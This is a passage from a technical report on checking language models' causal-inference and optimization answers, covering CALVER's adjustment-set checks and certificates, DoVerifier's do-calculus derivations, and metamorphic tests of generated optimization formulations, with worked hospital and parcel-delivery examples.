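E stands for an average, which for a yes/no outcome is a rate. The expression do(X=1) means that someone sets X to 1 from outside, regardless of what would normally determine it. On the graph, this deletes every arrow into X and leaves the rest of the graph unchanged. Half the patients would still be severely ill, so treating everyone would give a recovery rate of 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.70. Treating nobody would give 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.60, so the average effect is +0.10.

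Analysts usually have records of what happened, not the results of an experiment, so they estimate the effect by *adjustment*. They choose a set of variables S, compare treated and untreated people who have the same values of S, and average the differences over the population:

ψ(S) = Σₛ w(s) × [r₁(s) − r₀(s)]

Here r₁(s) and r₀(s) are the recovery rates of treated and untreated people whose values of S are s, and w(s) is the share of the population with those values.

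For S = {Z}, this gives 0.5 × 0.10 + 0.5 × 0.10 = +0.10, the true effect. With no adjustment (S = ∅), it gives 0.58 − 0.72 = −0.14. Both calculations are arithmetically correct, and we need the graph as well as the table of numbers to tell which one answers the question.

### The backdoor criterion

A *path* is any route between two variables that follows the arrows in either direction. In a chain (A→B→C) or a fork (A←B→C), A and C are normally associated, and holding B fixed removes the association. In a *collider* (A→B←C), A and C are unrelated until B is held fixed. Pearl's example is two independent coin tosses. Once a witness reports that at least one coin landed tails, learning that the first landed heads means the second landed tails.

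A set S *blocks* a path if the path contains at least one of the following:

- a variable in S that is the middle of a chain or fork;
- a collider that is outside S and has no descendant in S (a descendant is any variable that can be reached by following arrows forward).

If S blocks every path between X and Y, it *d-separates* them. X and Y are then independent given S in any data the graph could generate.

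Paths that follow the arrows from X to Y carry the effect of the treatment. A *backdoor path* begins with an arrow into X and carries an association unrelated to that effect. In the hospital graph, the only backdoor path is X←Z→Y. According to the *backdoor criterion*, adjusting for a set S gives the true effect if S contains no descendant of X and blocks every backdoor path. The set {Z} meets both conditions, but the empty set leaves X←Z→Y open.

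A program can test the blocking condition without listing the paths, which can be very numerous in a large graph. It first deletes the arrows out of X, so that only backdoor paths can still connect X and Y. It then discards every variable except X, Y, the members of S and their ancestors. Next, it links any two variables that have arrows into the same variable, and drops the arrowheads. Finally, it deletes the members of S. S passes if X and Y are no longer connected. In the hospital graph, the simplified network is X–Z–Y, so the set containing only Z passes and the empty set fails.

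More than one adjustment set may be valid. Vaidya and colleagues describe a graph in which U influences both X and Y, the effect of X on Y runs through M, and P influences only Y. Both {U} and {U, P} are valid, but {M} is invalid because M is a descendant of the treatment. A checker that compared answers with a single listed solution would wrongly reject one of the valid sets. In an audit of 21 valid answers selected by Vaidya and colleagues' checker, 11 differed from the answer listed in the benchmark.

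Adjusting for every available variable can produce a wrong answer. *Verifying formulas for interventional distributions* (Freni, Henckel and Weichwald, 2026) gives an example in which T raises M, M raises Y, and C is a common effect of T and Y. Setting T to 1 gives Y an average of 1. An analyst who mistakes C for a confounder and adjusts for it gets −1/3, which has the wrong sign. The same adjustment would be correct in a graph where C was a common cause of T and Y.

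### CALVER's six checks

Vaidya and colleagues built these graph tests into CALVER (Causal Axiom-Level Verification), which they described in August 2026. The language model writes each candidate as a *trace*, a record of its reasoning divided into six labelled slots. CALVER tests each slot, awards one point for each pass and returns the answer from the highest-scoring trace. If traces tie, it uses the earliest. The checker uses no answer key and no language model, and it scores a trace in 1 to 8 milliseconds on an ordinary processor.

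For the hospital, the question might be whether the treatment's average effect on recovery exceeds zero. The checks are:

1. **Graph.** The trace's graph must be readable and must match the graph supplied with the question.
2. **Query.** The trace must address the question that the user asked, with the right treatment and outcome. An analysis of how recovery affects treatment would fail.
3. **Strategy.** The proposed method must be valid on the graph. A trace that adjusts for {Z} passes the d-separation test, while a trace that adjusts for nothing fails it.
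4. **Derivation record.** The trace must declare an operation of the right type, such as backdoor adjustment, and apply it to the set it named. CALVER does not follow the argument itself.
5. **Computed result.** CALVER recalculates ψ(S) from the supplied probabilities. The figure in the trace must lie within a tolerance ε that the operator fixed in advance. A trace that adjusts for {Z} but reports −0.14 fails, because the correct figure is +0.10.
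6. **Answer.** The final answer must follow from the reported figure. A trace that reports +0.10 has to answer yes.

Some questions ask for an adjustment set or a path instead of a number. For those, CALVER recomputes whether the proposed set or path is valid and compares the result with the answer.

Vaidya and colleagues classify the derivation record as a test of format and origin, and the other checks as tests of meaning. This slightly overstates what the graph and query checks do, since they show only that the trace concerns the right problem. The graph check is even weaker when the model supplies the graph.

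An experiment on *CLEAR* suggests that CALVER's advantage comes from its test of validity. *CLEAR* (2024) is a benchmark of 2,808 questions about causal graphs, covering 20 kinds of task. Vaidya and colleagues used 126 of its problems that ask for any one valid object, of which there may be several. With the full score, CALVER selected a valid answer 42.1% of the time. When the researchers removed the test of validity but kept the tests of parsing, matching and format, the figure fell to 23.5%, slightly worse than always taking the first candidate (24.8%), so passing the remaining tests did not indicate that a trace was correct.

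For numerical questions, the last two checks matter more. The first four alone improved on a majority vote by 0.0 percentage points with a 1.5-billion-parameter model and by 0.2 points with a 7-billion-parameter model. All six improved on it by 1.6 and 3.8 points, respectively. Presumably many candidate answers used a workable adjustment set but contained calculation errors.

In *CausalReasoningBenchmark*, Sawarni, Tan and Syrgkanis (2026) also separate the choice of method (*identification*) from the calculation (*estimation*), and score each on 174 questions about real datasets. They argue that a single score for the final number hides which step went wrong.

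In *CausalVerify*, Zhang, Parra and Correia (2026) ran analyses written by nine models and found evidence that both steps fail. When the models followed research designs they had chosen, they recovered both the reference estimate and its standard error 15.0% of the time. The figure rose to 51.5% when the researchers substituted the reference design and its conventions for running the analysis. Poor designs and conventions therefore explain many of the failures, but nearly half the attempts still failed after the substitution. Analyses can also fail verification even when their code runs, as 15.5% did in a set of 426 that finished without an error.

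### The strict certificate

A score of six out of six does not guarantee a correct answer. The guarantee that Vaidya and colleagues prove for threshold questions covers only traces with a *strict certificate*. To earn one for a threshold τ, a trace must pass all six checks and meet two further conditions:

- the adjustment set S satisfies the full backdoor criterion, and so contains neither the treatment, nor the outcome, nor any descendant of the treatment;
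- the recalculated effect is further from the threshold than the tolerance, that is, |ψ(S) − τ| > ε.

The theorem concerns a treatment and an outcome that each take two values. It holds under these assumptions:

- *Correct graph.* The supplied DAG describes the process that generated the data, with no hidden common causes left out.
- *Correct distribution.* The supplied probabilities are the true ones for the population.
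- *Positivity.* Every combination of values of S that occurs in the population occurs among both treated and untreated people.

If they hold, any trace with a strict certificate gives the right yes/no answer.

Because S meets the backdoor criterion and positivity holds, ψ(S) equals the true effect. The fifth check ensures that the reported figure is within ε of the true effect. Since the true effect is more than ε from the threshold, the reported figure is on the same side of the threshold as the true effect. The sixth check ensures that the answer matches the reported figure.

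With a threshold of 0 and a tolerance of 0.02, the hospital trace that adjusts for {Z} receives a certificate, because any figure that CALVER accepts lies between 0.08 and 0.12 and the answer will therefore be yes. If the true effect were 0.01, a trace could report −0.005, which is off by only 0.015, and pass all six checks while wrongly answering no.

The set must also exclude the treatment, X. A set that contains X passes the separation test trivially, because holding X fixed leaves no variation in X to explain. A program that then fills in the set's values may overwrite "treated" and "untreated" with the same value. It would then compare a group with itself and estimate zero effect, however well the treatment worked.

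Positivity can fail in ordinary practice. If the doctors had treated every severe case, the records would contain no untreated severe patients, and the formula would need a recovery rate that nobody had observed.

The assumption of a correct distribution is also demanding, since analysts have a limited sample rather than the true probabilities. *CIVeX* (Rovai, 2026) accounts for sampling error when checking the actions of AI agents. It approves an action only if the graph allows the action's effect to be worked out and a cautious lower estimate of that effect is acceptable. Otherwise it can reject the action, call for an experiment or abstain. In 1,890 test cases, it approved no action that it should have stopped. Rovai also shows that if a checker relies on the sign of the raw association, its error rate must be at least the share of cases in which confounding makes that sign misleading.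 The bound on CIVeX's error rate, like CALVER's theorem, depends on a correct graph.

### The audit of high-scoring traces

Vaidya and colleagues measured how often the ordinary six-point score was misleading, using 2,376 traces from a 1.5-billion-parameter model that they had trained with rewards based on the checker. The threshold was 0 and the tolerance was 0.02. Of these traces, 585 passed every check and got the maximum score, but 51 of those 585 (8.7%) had the wrong answer.

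None of the 51 met the conditions for a strict certificate. In 45 cases, the effect was too close to the threshold, and in the other six the model had put the treatment in its own adjustment set.

The audit found no certified errors, which the theorem predicts because each problem came with a complete and correct causal model. The audit is therefore a useful test of the software, but it offers no evidence about problems where the graph is in doubt. Separate tests also suggest that the graph code is reliable, since CALVER's d-separation routine agreed with an independent implementation in all 150,000 comparisons.

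Requiring a certificate reduces the share of problems that are decided. On 48 problems the true effect was within 0.02 of zero. CALVER's ordinary selection was right on about two-thirds of them, but the strict rules do not certify such answers, right or wrong. An operator could narrow this range around zero by choosing a smaller tolerance, though the model would then have to report its figures more precisely.

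### When the graph is wrong

CALVER takes the supplied graph as given and issues no warning if an arrow is missing or points the wrong way.

To measure how much this matters, Vaidya and colleagues kept a set of CLEAR candidates fixed and damaged only the graph the checker used. They still graded the selected answers against the original graph.

| Graph used by the checker | Gain over a majority vote |
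|---|---|
| Intact | 14.7 points |
| 10% of arrows deleted | 13.7 points |
| 10% of arrows reversed | 11.5 points |
| 25% of arrows altered in mixed ways | 10.4 points |
| Fully corrupted | 6.6 points |

The gain shrinks slowly at first because many arrows have no bearing on a given question. The result of checking an adjustment set depends only on whether the set contains the treatment, the outcome or a descendant of the treatment, and on whether it blocks the backdoor paths. Two graphs that agree on these points give the same result, even if they differ everywhere else. This may also explain why some gain remains even when the graph is fully corrupted, since a badly damaged graph can still agree with the true one on particular questions. For example, reversing every arrow in a simple chain leaves its d-separations unchanged.

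These averages don't guarantee that an individual answer is right, because one arrow can decide the result. Suppose the hospital's analyst forgets that severity affects recovery and omits Z→Y. The faulty graph is Z→X→Y, which has no backdoor path from X to Y, so the empty set passes. CALVER recalculates the effect as −0.14, matches it to the trace and accepts the false answer that the treatment doesn't help, because every step is correct relative to the faulty graph. The trace also meets the strict conditions, since −0.14 is far from the threshold.

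On the same faulty graph, {Z} also passes, with an effect of +0.10. Two traces with opposite answers would then have full scores and strict certificates, and CALVER would return whichever came first. An operator could use this conflict as a warning. Vaidya and colleagues prove that all valid adjustment sets give the same effect under the theorem's assumptions, so if two certified traces disagree by more than the tolerances allow, at least one assumption must be false.

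Data can sometimes show that a graph is wrong. Pearl notes that no single causal assumption can be tested alone, but together the assumptions often imply that certain variables are independent. The graph without Z→Y implies that, among treated patients, severity is unrelated to recovery. In the table, however, these patients' recovery rate is 90% at one severity level and 50% at the other, which contradicts the graph.

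Other mistakes in the graph can't be detected from the data. Suppose Z were a complication that the treatment can cause, rather than severity on admission. The arrow would then run from X to Z. This graph has an arrow between every pair of variables, so it implies no independence and fits the hospital's numbers exactly as well as the original. But the right answer is now −0.14, because the treatment's effect includes the complications it causes. The separation test alone would still pass {Z}, since deleting the arrows out of X leaves X with no connections. The strict certificate would reject {Z} because Z is a descendant of the treatment. To choose between the graphs, someone has to know how Z came about. Here it is enough to know whether Z came before or after the treatment, but Pearl gives examples in which adjusting for a variable that precedes the treatment introduces a bias.

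A related problem arises when a common cause U of the treatment and the outcome is missing from the records, because no adjustment can then block X←U→Y, as *Potential Outcome and Directed Acyclic Graph Approaches to Causality* (2019) explains. CALVER can handle graphs that mark such hidden causes with two-headed arrows, and it would reject every adjustment set if the hospital graph marked U this way. But it would accept the empty set if the graph's author had not thought of U and so left it out.

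Counting the wrong arrows in a causal graph is a poor way to judge whether it is good enough for a checker. Vaidya and colleagues describe a graph that matches the true one except for a single missing arrow from a confounder to the outcome. If both graphs also contain 100 irrelevant arrows, their similarity is 0.995 on F1, a standard score with a maximum of 1, but a checker using the faulty graph would accept an invalid adjustment. They also show that a checker can reach the right verdict on a particular question using a graph with nearly every arrow wrong.

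*Structural Intervention Distance (SID) for Evaluating Causal Graphs* (2013) introduced a measure better suited to this purpose. For each pair of variables, it takes the direct causes of the first variable in the proposed graph and checks whether adjusting for them is valid, according to the true graph, for estimating the first variable's effect on the second. The distance is the number of pairs for which the adjustment is invalid. *Adjustment Identification Distance* (2024) extends the idea to other ways of choosing what to adjust for. Both measures require the true graph, so researchers can use them to compare methods of building graphs, but a hospital could not use them to certify a graph it had built itself.

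An operator who doubts the graph can prefer answers that would remain valid despite some errors in it, although CALVER gives every valid adjustment set the same credit. *Model-oriented Graph Distances via Partially Ordered Sets* (2025) examines a graph in which an analyst may adjust for v₃, for v₄ or for both. Adjusting for both is the most robust choice, because it remains valid in every altered graph where adjusting for either variable alone would be valid, and in some where one of them would fail. This result is specific to that graph. If an extra variable might be a collider, as C was in the case from Freni and colleagues, the larger set could be riskier.

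### Correct answers that fail the checks

A low CALVER score does not prove that an answer is wrong. In the audit, only 45.1% of the traces with correct answers reached the maximum score. Some of the rest may have been lucky guesses, since guesses on yes/no questions are often right. Others left out a slot or filled it in badly. In one CLEAR pool, a trace with a valid separating set scored one point while a trace with an invalid set scored four. The score therefore does not offer sound rejection, as defined earlier, although the strict certificate does offer sound acceptance under its assumptions.

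The backdoor criterion itself also excludes some correct methods. Suppose a treatment affects recovery and separately causes a harmless rash, with no confounding. Adjusting for the rash doesn't change the estimated effect, because the rash is unrelated to recovery among patients with the same treatment. The criterion still rejects the adjustment because the rash is a descendant of the treatment. A complete test of adjustment sets exists and would accept it.

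Some effects can be calculated even when no adjustment set is valid. Pearl describes a treatment that acts only through a measured intermediate variable, while unmeasured factors influence both the treatment and the outcome. With the *front-door* method, an analyst estimates the treatment's effect on the intermediate variable, then that variable's effect on the outcome, and combines the two. The resulting formula is not a backdoor adjustment, so a checker that recognises only valid adjustment sets cannot approve it. The checker has to test the whole formula, for example by deriving it from the graph with the rules of do-calculus.

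## Checking a causal expression by deriving it

CALVER's adjustment test covers one kind of method. A more general approach is to write the causal quantity as an expression and check whether a fixed set of rules can turn it into the expression a model proposed. The rules are usually those of *do-calculus*, which Pearl introduced in 1995.

### What a causal expression says

P(Y | do(X), Z) is the probability of the outcome Y among cases with a given value of Z, after someone intervenes to set X. In the hospital example, P(recovery | treated) is 58%, the recovery rate of the patients doctors chose to treat. P(recovery | do(treated)) is 70%, the recovery rate if the hospital treated everyone. The two values differ because severity confounds the first.

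Among severely ill patients, however, P(recovery | treated, severe) and P(recovery | do(treated), severe) are both 50%. Severity is the only common cause of treatment and recovery in the graph, so within this group the recovery rate is the same whether doctors chose the treatment or someone imposed it.

A comparison of strings would reject both pairs. Softer measures of similarity can accept expressions that aren't equivalent. BERTScore, which compares texts through a language model's internal representations, gave P(Y) a score of 0.91 out of 1 as a match for P(Y | X), although P(Y) ignores X. Comparing the expressions' numerical values is often impossible, because many causal questions don't come with the full table of probabilities. Two expressions might also agree in one table by coincidence, whereas a derivation shows that they agree in every table the graph could generate.

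### The three rules

Pearl (2012), in *The Do-Calculus Revisited*, states the rules for four separate groups of variables: the outcome Y, the variables X that someone has set, the variables Z that the rule acts on, and any other observed variables W. A program can test each rule's condition by deleting some arrows from the causal graph and checking for d-separation.

1. *Add or remove an observation.* P(y | do(x), z, w) = P(y | do(x), w) if X and W d-separate Y from Z after the deletion of all arrows into X. Here Z carries no further information about the outcome.
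2. *Exchange an action and an observation.* P(y | do(x), do(z), w) = P(y | do(x), z, w) if X and W d-separate Y from Z after the deletion of all arrows into X and out of Z. Only backdoor paths from Z can survive this deletion. If all of them are blocked, seeing a value of Z is as informative about Y as setting it.
3. *Add or remove an action.* P(y | do(x), do(z), w) = P(y | do(x), w) if X and W d-separate Y from Z after the deletion of all arrows into X and into Z(W). Z(W) contains the members of Z that are not ancestors of any variable in W once the arrows into X are gone. Here setting Z makes no difference to Y.

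The exception for ancestors in the third rule prevents a mistake. Suppose a useless drug causes a rash, and doctors give it mostly to severely ill patients. If the hospital instead assigns the drug regardless of severity, a rash doesn't help predict recovery. In ordinary records, a rash suggests that the patient took the drug and was therefore probably very ill. Removing do(drug) while keeping the rash would therefore change the probability of recovery, so the exception forbids it.

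Together with ordinary probability, the rules yield the adjustment formula for the hospital:

P(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P(y | do(x), z) × P(z | do(x)), by ordinary probability

= Σ_z P(y | x, z) × P(z | do(x)), by rule 2

= Σ_z P(y | x, z) × P(z), by rule 3

The last line contains no do, so the hospital can calculate the 70% from its records.

### DoVerifier's search

DoVerifier, the checker that *Uncovering Hidden Correctness in LLM Causal Reasoning via Symbolic Verification* introduced in January 2026, automates this kind of derivation. It takes a causal graph, a model's expression and a reference answer. A parser first puts both expressions into a standard form, so that the order of the variables doesn't matter. The search then works as follows:

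1. Put the model's expression in a queue and mark it as visited.
2. Take the first expression from the queue. If it matches the reference answer, return the steps that led to it.
3. Otherwise, if the number of steps so far is below the limit, apply every rule whose condition holds. Add each new expression to the end of the queue.
4. Repeat until the queue is empty, then report that no derivation was found.

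This is a *breadth-first* search, which tries every one-step derivation before any two-step derivation and therefore finds a shortest one.

In the paper's main example, a model outputs P(F | do(C), do(A), do(B), D) and the reference answer is P(F | do(B)). In the graph, once B is set, setting A or C has no effect on F, and D gives no further information about F. This would hold if, for instance, A and C influenced F only through B, and D were a side effect of B. Rule 3 removes do(A) and then do(C), and rule 1 removes D. The two expressions are therefore equal, but an exact string match would mark the model's answer wrong.

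The older R package dosearch, which CRAN lists as *Causal Effect Identification from Multiple Incomplete Data Sources*, also searches with these rules, but it looks for a formula that computes an effect from the available data. DoVerifier starts with a formula that a model has already written. It can also match two expressions even when neither can be computed from observational data. For example, it can turn P(Y | do(X), do(W), Z) into P(Y | do(X), Z) by removing an irrelevant do(W).

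### What the guarantees cover

Each step in a DoVerifier derivation applies a valid rule whose condition the program has tested, so any derivation it returns proves that the two expressions are equal under the graph. Its acceptances are therefore sound, in this report's sense, provided that the graph is right and the parser has read the expressions correctly.

One part of the completeness claim is that an unlimited search will connect any two expressions that the program's rules can connect. A search limited to five steps returns "no derivation found" both for a pair that needs six steps and for a pair that is truly different. An operator who gets this result should therefore treat the answer as undecided, not wrong.

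On small graphs, the limit is hardly necessary. For a fixed outcome, each other variable is set, observed or absent, so a graph with n variables allows at most 3^(n−1) expressions of this form. The maximum is 27 for four variables and 19,683 for ten, few enough to search exhaustively, but more than a billion for twenty.

According to the other part, the rules can connect any two expressions that are equal in every model that fits the graph. The paper bases this on the completeness of do-calculus, which is a narrower result. *Pearl's Calculus of Intervention Is Complete* (Huang and Valtorta, 2012) gives a 2006 proof that the rules can turn any effect computable from observational data into a formula without do. Such derivations often need sums and products, as the hospital's did. DoVerifier, as the paper defines it, rewrites a single term of the form P(Y | …) into another single term, so it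 can't express the adjustment formula or the front-door formula, which are sums of products. The theorem also doesn't cover pairs of expressions that observational data cannot determine, though DoVerifier is meant to handle them.

Whether do-calculus is complete depends on the problem. *On the Incompleteness of do-calculus for Universal Identifiability* (Kivva, Novik and Kiyavash, 2026) confirms completeness for several standard problems but shows that it fails when an analyst has an arbitrary collection of partial tables. In the paper's counterexample, the analyst knows how X varies with Z, how X varies with T, and how Z varies with W. Given the graph, these three tables determine the joint distribution of W and T, but no sequence of do-calculus and probability rules produces it.

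### Tests on synthetic pairs and CLadder

The researchers first tested DoVerifier on more than 10,000 synthetic pairs of expressions, using random graphs with at most ten variables. They built each pair by applying one to four valid rules to a starting expression. With a limit of five steps, DoVerifier achieved 100% precision and recall. This is a useful test of the software, but it is demanding only for recall, because the paper describes only equivalent pairs, and a checker can't falsely accept those.

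The second test used CLadder, a benchmark of causal questions with known graphs and reference expressions. Four small models from 2023 and 2024 answered the questions. The researchers graded the answers by exact match, by asking GPT-4o whether each answer was equivalent to the reference expression, and by running DoVerifier with a limit of 20 steps. The last column gives DoVerifier's grades after the feedback experiment described below.

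| Share of answers graded correct | Exact match | GPT-4o judge | DoVerifier | DoVerifier, after feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1-8B | 57% | 60% | 73% | 93% |
| Mistral-7B | 58% | 80% | 94% | 99% |
| Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct | 88% | 66% | 90% | 98% |
| Gemma-7B-it | 80% | 58% | 84% | 87% |

DoVerifier recovered many answers from the two models that often used a different form from the reference, but added only 2 to 4 points for the other two. The judge did worse than exact match on the latter two. For Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct, it must have rejected exact matches that made up at least 22% of all answers. The researchers suspect that including the causal graph in the judge's prompt led it to overinterpret the structure.

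Most of the equivalences DoVerifier found relied on replacing an action with an observation, as rule 2 allows. Such replacements depend heavily on the graph. If a model supplies its own graph and leaves out a confounder, applying rule 2 will wrongly equate P(Y | do(X)) with P(Y | X).

CLadder now leaves little room for improvement. The DoVerifier paper acknowledges that some frontier models score near the ceiling, and *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Causal Reasoning* (Li, Shen and colleagues, 2026) reports 95.33% for a model trained to build causal graphs, against 94.8% for humans. A derivation check could be more useful on larger graphs, which allow many more equivalent expressions, but the DoVerifier paper doesn't test models on them.

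### Feedback without a proof

In the feedback experiment, a separate routine checked each model's graph and expression without access to the reference answer. It added one of four fixed messages to the original prompt, and the model answered again. Accuracy rose for all four models, by 3 to 20 points. The paper calls this a proof of concept, because asking again may have helped regardless of the message's content. A control group that was only asked to try again would have separated the effect of the message from the effect of a second attempt.

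The messages don't share DoVerifier's guarantee. A derivation step preserves the value of an expression, whereas following a message can change it.

The first message applies when none of the observed variables is informative about the outcome. Rule 1 then allows us to remove them. If the hospital also recorded blood type, and blood type was irrelevant to recovery, P(recovery | do(treated), blood type) would reduce to P(recovery | do(treated)), or 70%. But the expression recommended in the message, P(Y), drops the treatment too, which gives P(recovery), or 65% in the hospital.

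The second message advises against conditioning on a mediator, a variable through which a cause affects the outcome. This advice is sensible for estimating a treatment's total effect but wrong for the *controlled direct effect*, which Pearl defines by setting the mediator to a fixed value and changing the treatment.

The third message is the most doubtful. When an observed variable Z is a common cause of the treatment X and the outcome, the paper suggests replacing Z with do(Z) where feasible, because intervening on Z may help remove confounding bias. But the expression already contains do(X), which cuts the arrow from Z to X, so Z no longer causes any confounding bias. In the hospital example, P(recovery | do(treated), severe) and P(recovery | do(treated), do(severe)) are both 50%, while calculating the treatment's average effect requires the 70% figure.

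To get the 70%, an analyst has to adjust for severity. Intervening on severity would instead estimate what would happen if someone made every patient severely ill, which no hospital could test. The two results can differ if, for example, an unrecorded frailty makes patients both more severely ill and less likely to recover, because observed severity then carries information about frailty that imposed severity does not. The paper also mentions front-door adjustment in support of its advice, but that method requires no intervention on the confounder. The message recommends do(Z) only "if you intend an intervention", so it is more cautious than the paper's explanation.

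According to the fourth message, conditioning on Z may bias the result if Z and the outcome are not d-separated given the other variables. Severity meets this condition because it directly affects recovery, yet adjusting for severity removes the bias in the hospital's records.

Despite these faults, the revised answers matched the references more often. According to the paper, feedback often helped when a model had written P(Y | X) instead of P(Y | do(X)), and helped less when the model had invented a variable or drawn the wrong graph. The routine also doesn't take the question as input, so its feedback can lead a model to a valid expression that answers a different question.

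### Choosing a candidate without a reference answer

DoVerifier's main test needs a reference answer, which an agent does not have in practice. Vaidya and colleagues adapted the test to choose among candidate expressions. For each of 240 questions about identifying causal effects, a model proposed eight expressions. The prover tried to derive each one under the graph, and the selector returned the first one the prover could derive. If the prover could derive none, the question counted as wrong.

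Accuracy rose from 49.6% for the first candidate to 80.0% for the selected one. It rose from 57.1% to 93.5% on questions with a confounder, and from 31.6% to 64.6% on questions designed to lead the model to misuse a mediator.

Every expression that the selector returned was correct, and all the failures came from the 48 pools in which the prover could not prove any candidate. The prover proved 1,013 of the 1,920 candidates, or 53%. If each candidate had independently had a 53% chance of being proved, 99.8% of the pools would have contained at least one provable candidate. The model's failures instead clustered on particular questions, where drawing a few more samples may not help much.

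Before generating any candidates, Vaidya and colleagues checked each question and kept it only if the prover could derive the intended answer and failed to derive a plausible wrong one. All 240 questions passed, so the result provides little evidence about questions whose answers the prover cannot derive. The only baseline was the first candidate, so the comparison does not show how much of the gain a simple majority vote would have achieved.

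## Testing how a generated model responds to changed inputs

A checker can change one input to a delivery problem, solve it again and see whether the answer changes in a way the problem allows. This check is useful because there is no causal graph to derive a delivery plan from, and usually nobody knows in advance what the cheapest plan costs.

Software testers call this *metamorphic testing*. *Metamorphic Testing* (Chen, Cheung and Yiu, 1998) illustrated it with a program that finds the shortest route through a network. In a large network, it is hard to confirm that a route is the shortest. But if every road has the same length in both directions, the distance from x to y must equal the distance from y to x. A program that returns 12 km one way and 14 km the other has made a mistake, even if nobody knows the true distance. The required link between the two results is called a *metamorphic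 relation*. *From Untestable to Testable* (2026) points out that one relation can be used for millions of generated tests without any labelled answers.

The method is reliable only if its relations are correct. *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, gives the example that replacing a word in a text with a synonym should not change the sentiment label a program assigns to it. This is plausible, but synonyms can differ in tone, which could change the correct label. In *Investigating Metamorphic Fuzz Oracle Enhancement via Large Language Models* (2026), a language model wrote a relation for software that reads YAML, a format for configuration files. The relation assumed that extra spaces at the end of a file make no difference, but in some YAML text blocks they do, so the test raised false alarms. Li and Hai chose optimization because its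 theory supplies proven relations.

### Optimization models that run but are wrong

An optimization model, or *formulation*, specifies which quantities someone can choose, which constraints the choice must satisfy and what to minimize or maximize. A program called a solver then finds the best choice. Language models can write formulations from a description in words, but a solver can return an optimum even when the formulation doesn't match the problem described.

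In *ReLoop*, Lian, Sun and colleagues (2026) call these cases silent failures. On their 190 retail inventory problems, the solver found a solution for 91.1% of the programs that DeepSeek-V3.2 wrote, but only 0.5% of the programs were correct. Newer models still make such mistakes. Implementation and delivery errors were the largest category for only two of the eleven models that *OR-License* (2026) examined on complete operations research projects. Badly stated constraints accounted for 42.7% of Claude Opus 5's errors.

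Suppose a firm must move 200 parcels. A van carries 10 parcels per trip, each trip costs $10, and the firm can make at most 30 trips. With x for the number of trips, the formulation is:

minimize 10x, subject to 10x ≥ 200 and x ≤ 30.

The best plan is 20 trips for $200. Suppose a language model instead writes the constraint "at least 30 trips" (x ≥ 30). The solver then returns 30 trips for $300, which looks reasonable.

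To test the formulation, the checker raises the limit from 30 to 40. A higher limit, like the larger budget described earlier, can't make the best plan worse. With the correct constraint, the cheapest plan still costs $200. With the faulty one, its cost rises from $300 to $400. This couldn't happen if the formulation treated the number as an upper limit, so the checker can reject the formulation without knowing that the right answer is $200.

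### Slots and their types

Li and Hai, whose paper appeared in July 2026, call each number in a description a *slot*. Each slot has one of six types, which determine how the optimum may respond:

| Type | Example | If the number rises |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity | at most 30 trips | the best cost cannot rise |
| Requirement | 200 parcels | the best cost cannot fall |
| Rate | 10 parcels per trip | the best cost cannot rise |
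| Cost | $10 per trip | the best cost cannot fall |
| Reward | income per item sold | the best profit cannot fall |
| Ratio | at least 30% of trips by electric van | the best cost cannot fall |

Whether increasing an input helps or hurts the plan can depend on the constraint. Carrying more parcels per trip helps the firm meet its requirement, but using more fuel per trip would use up a limited supply and could only make the plan worse.

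The labels also record which activity each number belongs to and whether the goal is to minimize or maximize. A separate extraction step gets all of this from the text. A formulation is *role-faithful* if it has the right goal and uses each slot only in the position its type implies, with its value unchanged. For example, a capacity may appear only as the upper limit in one constraint.

### Six classes of test

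Each test has preconditions, and the checker skips the test when it can't confirm them. Some preconditions need a *declared formulation*, a trusted reference already written for the problem.

1. *Direction.* The checker changes one slot and confirms that the optimum does not move the wrong way. For costs, rates and ratios, this requires that no activity can be negative, which is true of van trips.
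2. *Curvature.* The checker raises a requirement in two equal steps. The second step must cost at least as much as the first, because a correct plan uses the cheapest options first. Whole trips would break this rule: 200 parcels cost $200, while 201 and 202 both cost $210, so the first extra parcel costs $10 and the second costs nothing. The checker therefore allows fractional trips in this test. It also needs a finite optimum at all three points.
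3. *Crush.* The checker sets a capacity to zero or a requirement to a huge number. If the firm can't make any trips, no plan moves 200 parcels, and the solver must report that the problem has no solution. A formulation that omits the trip limit still returns $200. The checker runs this test only if the declared formulation has no solution after the same change.
4. *Prohibitive limit.* Making an activity extremely expensive must give the same result as banning it, provided that some plan works without it. Suppose a courier will take any parcel for $2. At $1 million per van trip, the best plan uses only the courier and costs $400, as it would if the firm had no vans. A formulation that left the van's cost out of the objective would report $0 at any price, but $400 with vans banned.
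5. *Annihilation.* With every requirement set to zero, the best plan is to do nothing, and its cost must be exactly zero. This applies to minimization problems that have no fixed charge and no other rule that forces activity. If the declared formulation meets these conditions, the version with at least 30 trips fails, because it still costs $300.
6. *Exchange.* If two activities play identical roles, swapping all their numbers must leave the optimum unchanged.

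To see what the exchange test adds, suppose the firm has two vans, each carrying 10 parcels per trip and making at most 15 trips. Van A costs $10 per trip and van B costs $12. The best plan uses A 15 times and B 5 times, and costs $210. Swapping the two prices leaves the minimum cost unchanged. A formulation that multiplies A's price by ten returns $680 before the swap and $750 after it.

Before any of these tests, the checker compares the formulation's goal with the text, which exposes a formulation that maximizes cost instead of minimizing it. Li and Hai also include tests that apply to any optimization model of this kind, such as checking that deleting a constraint never makes the best plan worse. These general tests can expose faults in the code that calls the solver, but they can't show that the formulation describes the wrong problem.

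### Why a failure proves more than a pass

Li and Hai prove that a formulation faithful to the labelled quantities passes every test whose preconditions hold. A formulation that fails such a test is therefore unfaithful, so the tests offer sound rejection, as defined earlier.

The proof has two practical limits. If the extraction step labels a quantity wrongly, a correct formulation can fail. The prohibitive-limit test also calls for an infinite price, which no program can set, so the software tries two large prices and accepts the formulation if the results are converging. With prices of a million and a billion, it wrongly rejected correct formulations in which one cost was ten billion times another. Larger prices solved the problem. Few firms have costs that far apart, but the guarantee of no false alarms depends on the test prices being large enough.

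Passing a test proves much less. A formulation that omits the trip limit gives a cost of $200 whether the limit is 30 or 40, so it passes the direction test. The test has to allow an unchanged cost because the correct formulation's cost doesn't change either. Even a formulation that passes every test may be wrong at values the checker didn't try.

An exact comparison covers every possible decision, but it needs a second formulation. *ORSMT* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compares a language model's code with the mathematics that the same model wrote. A logic solver searches for a decision that one version allows and the other forbids, and checks whether both versions rank decisions in the same order. Within a ten-second limit, it settled 94.6% of 3,034 problems. But the two versions would still match if the language model left the trip limit out of both.

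### Comparison with a threshold

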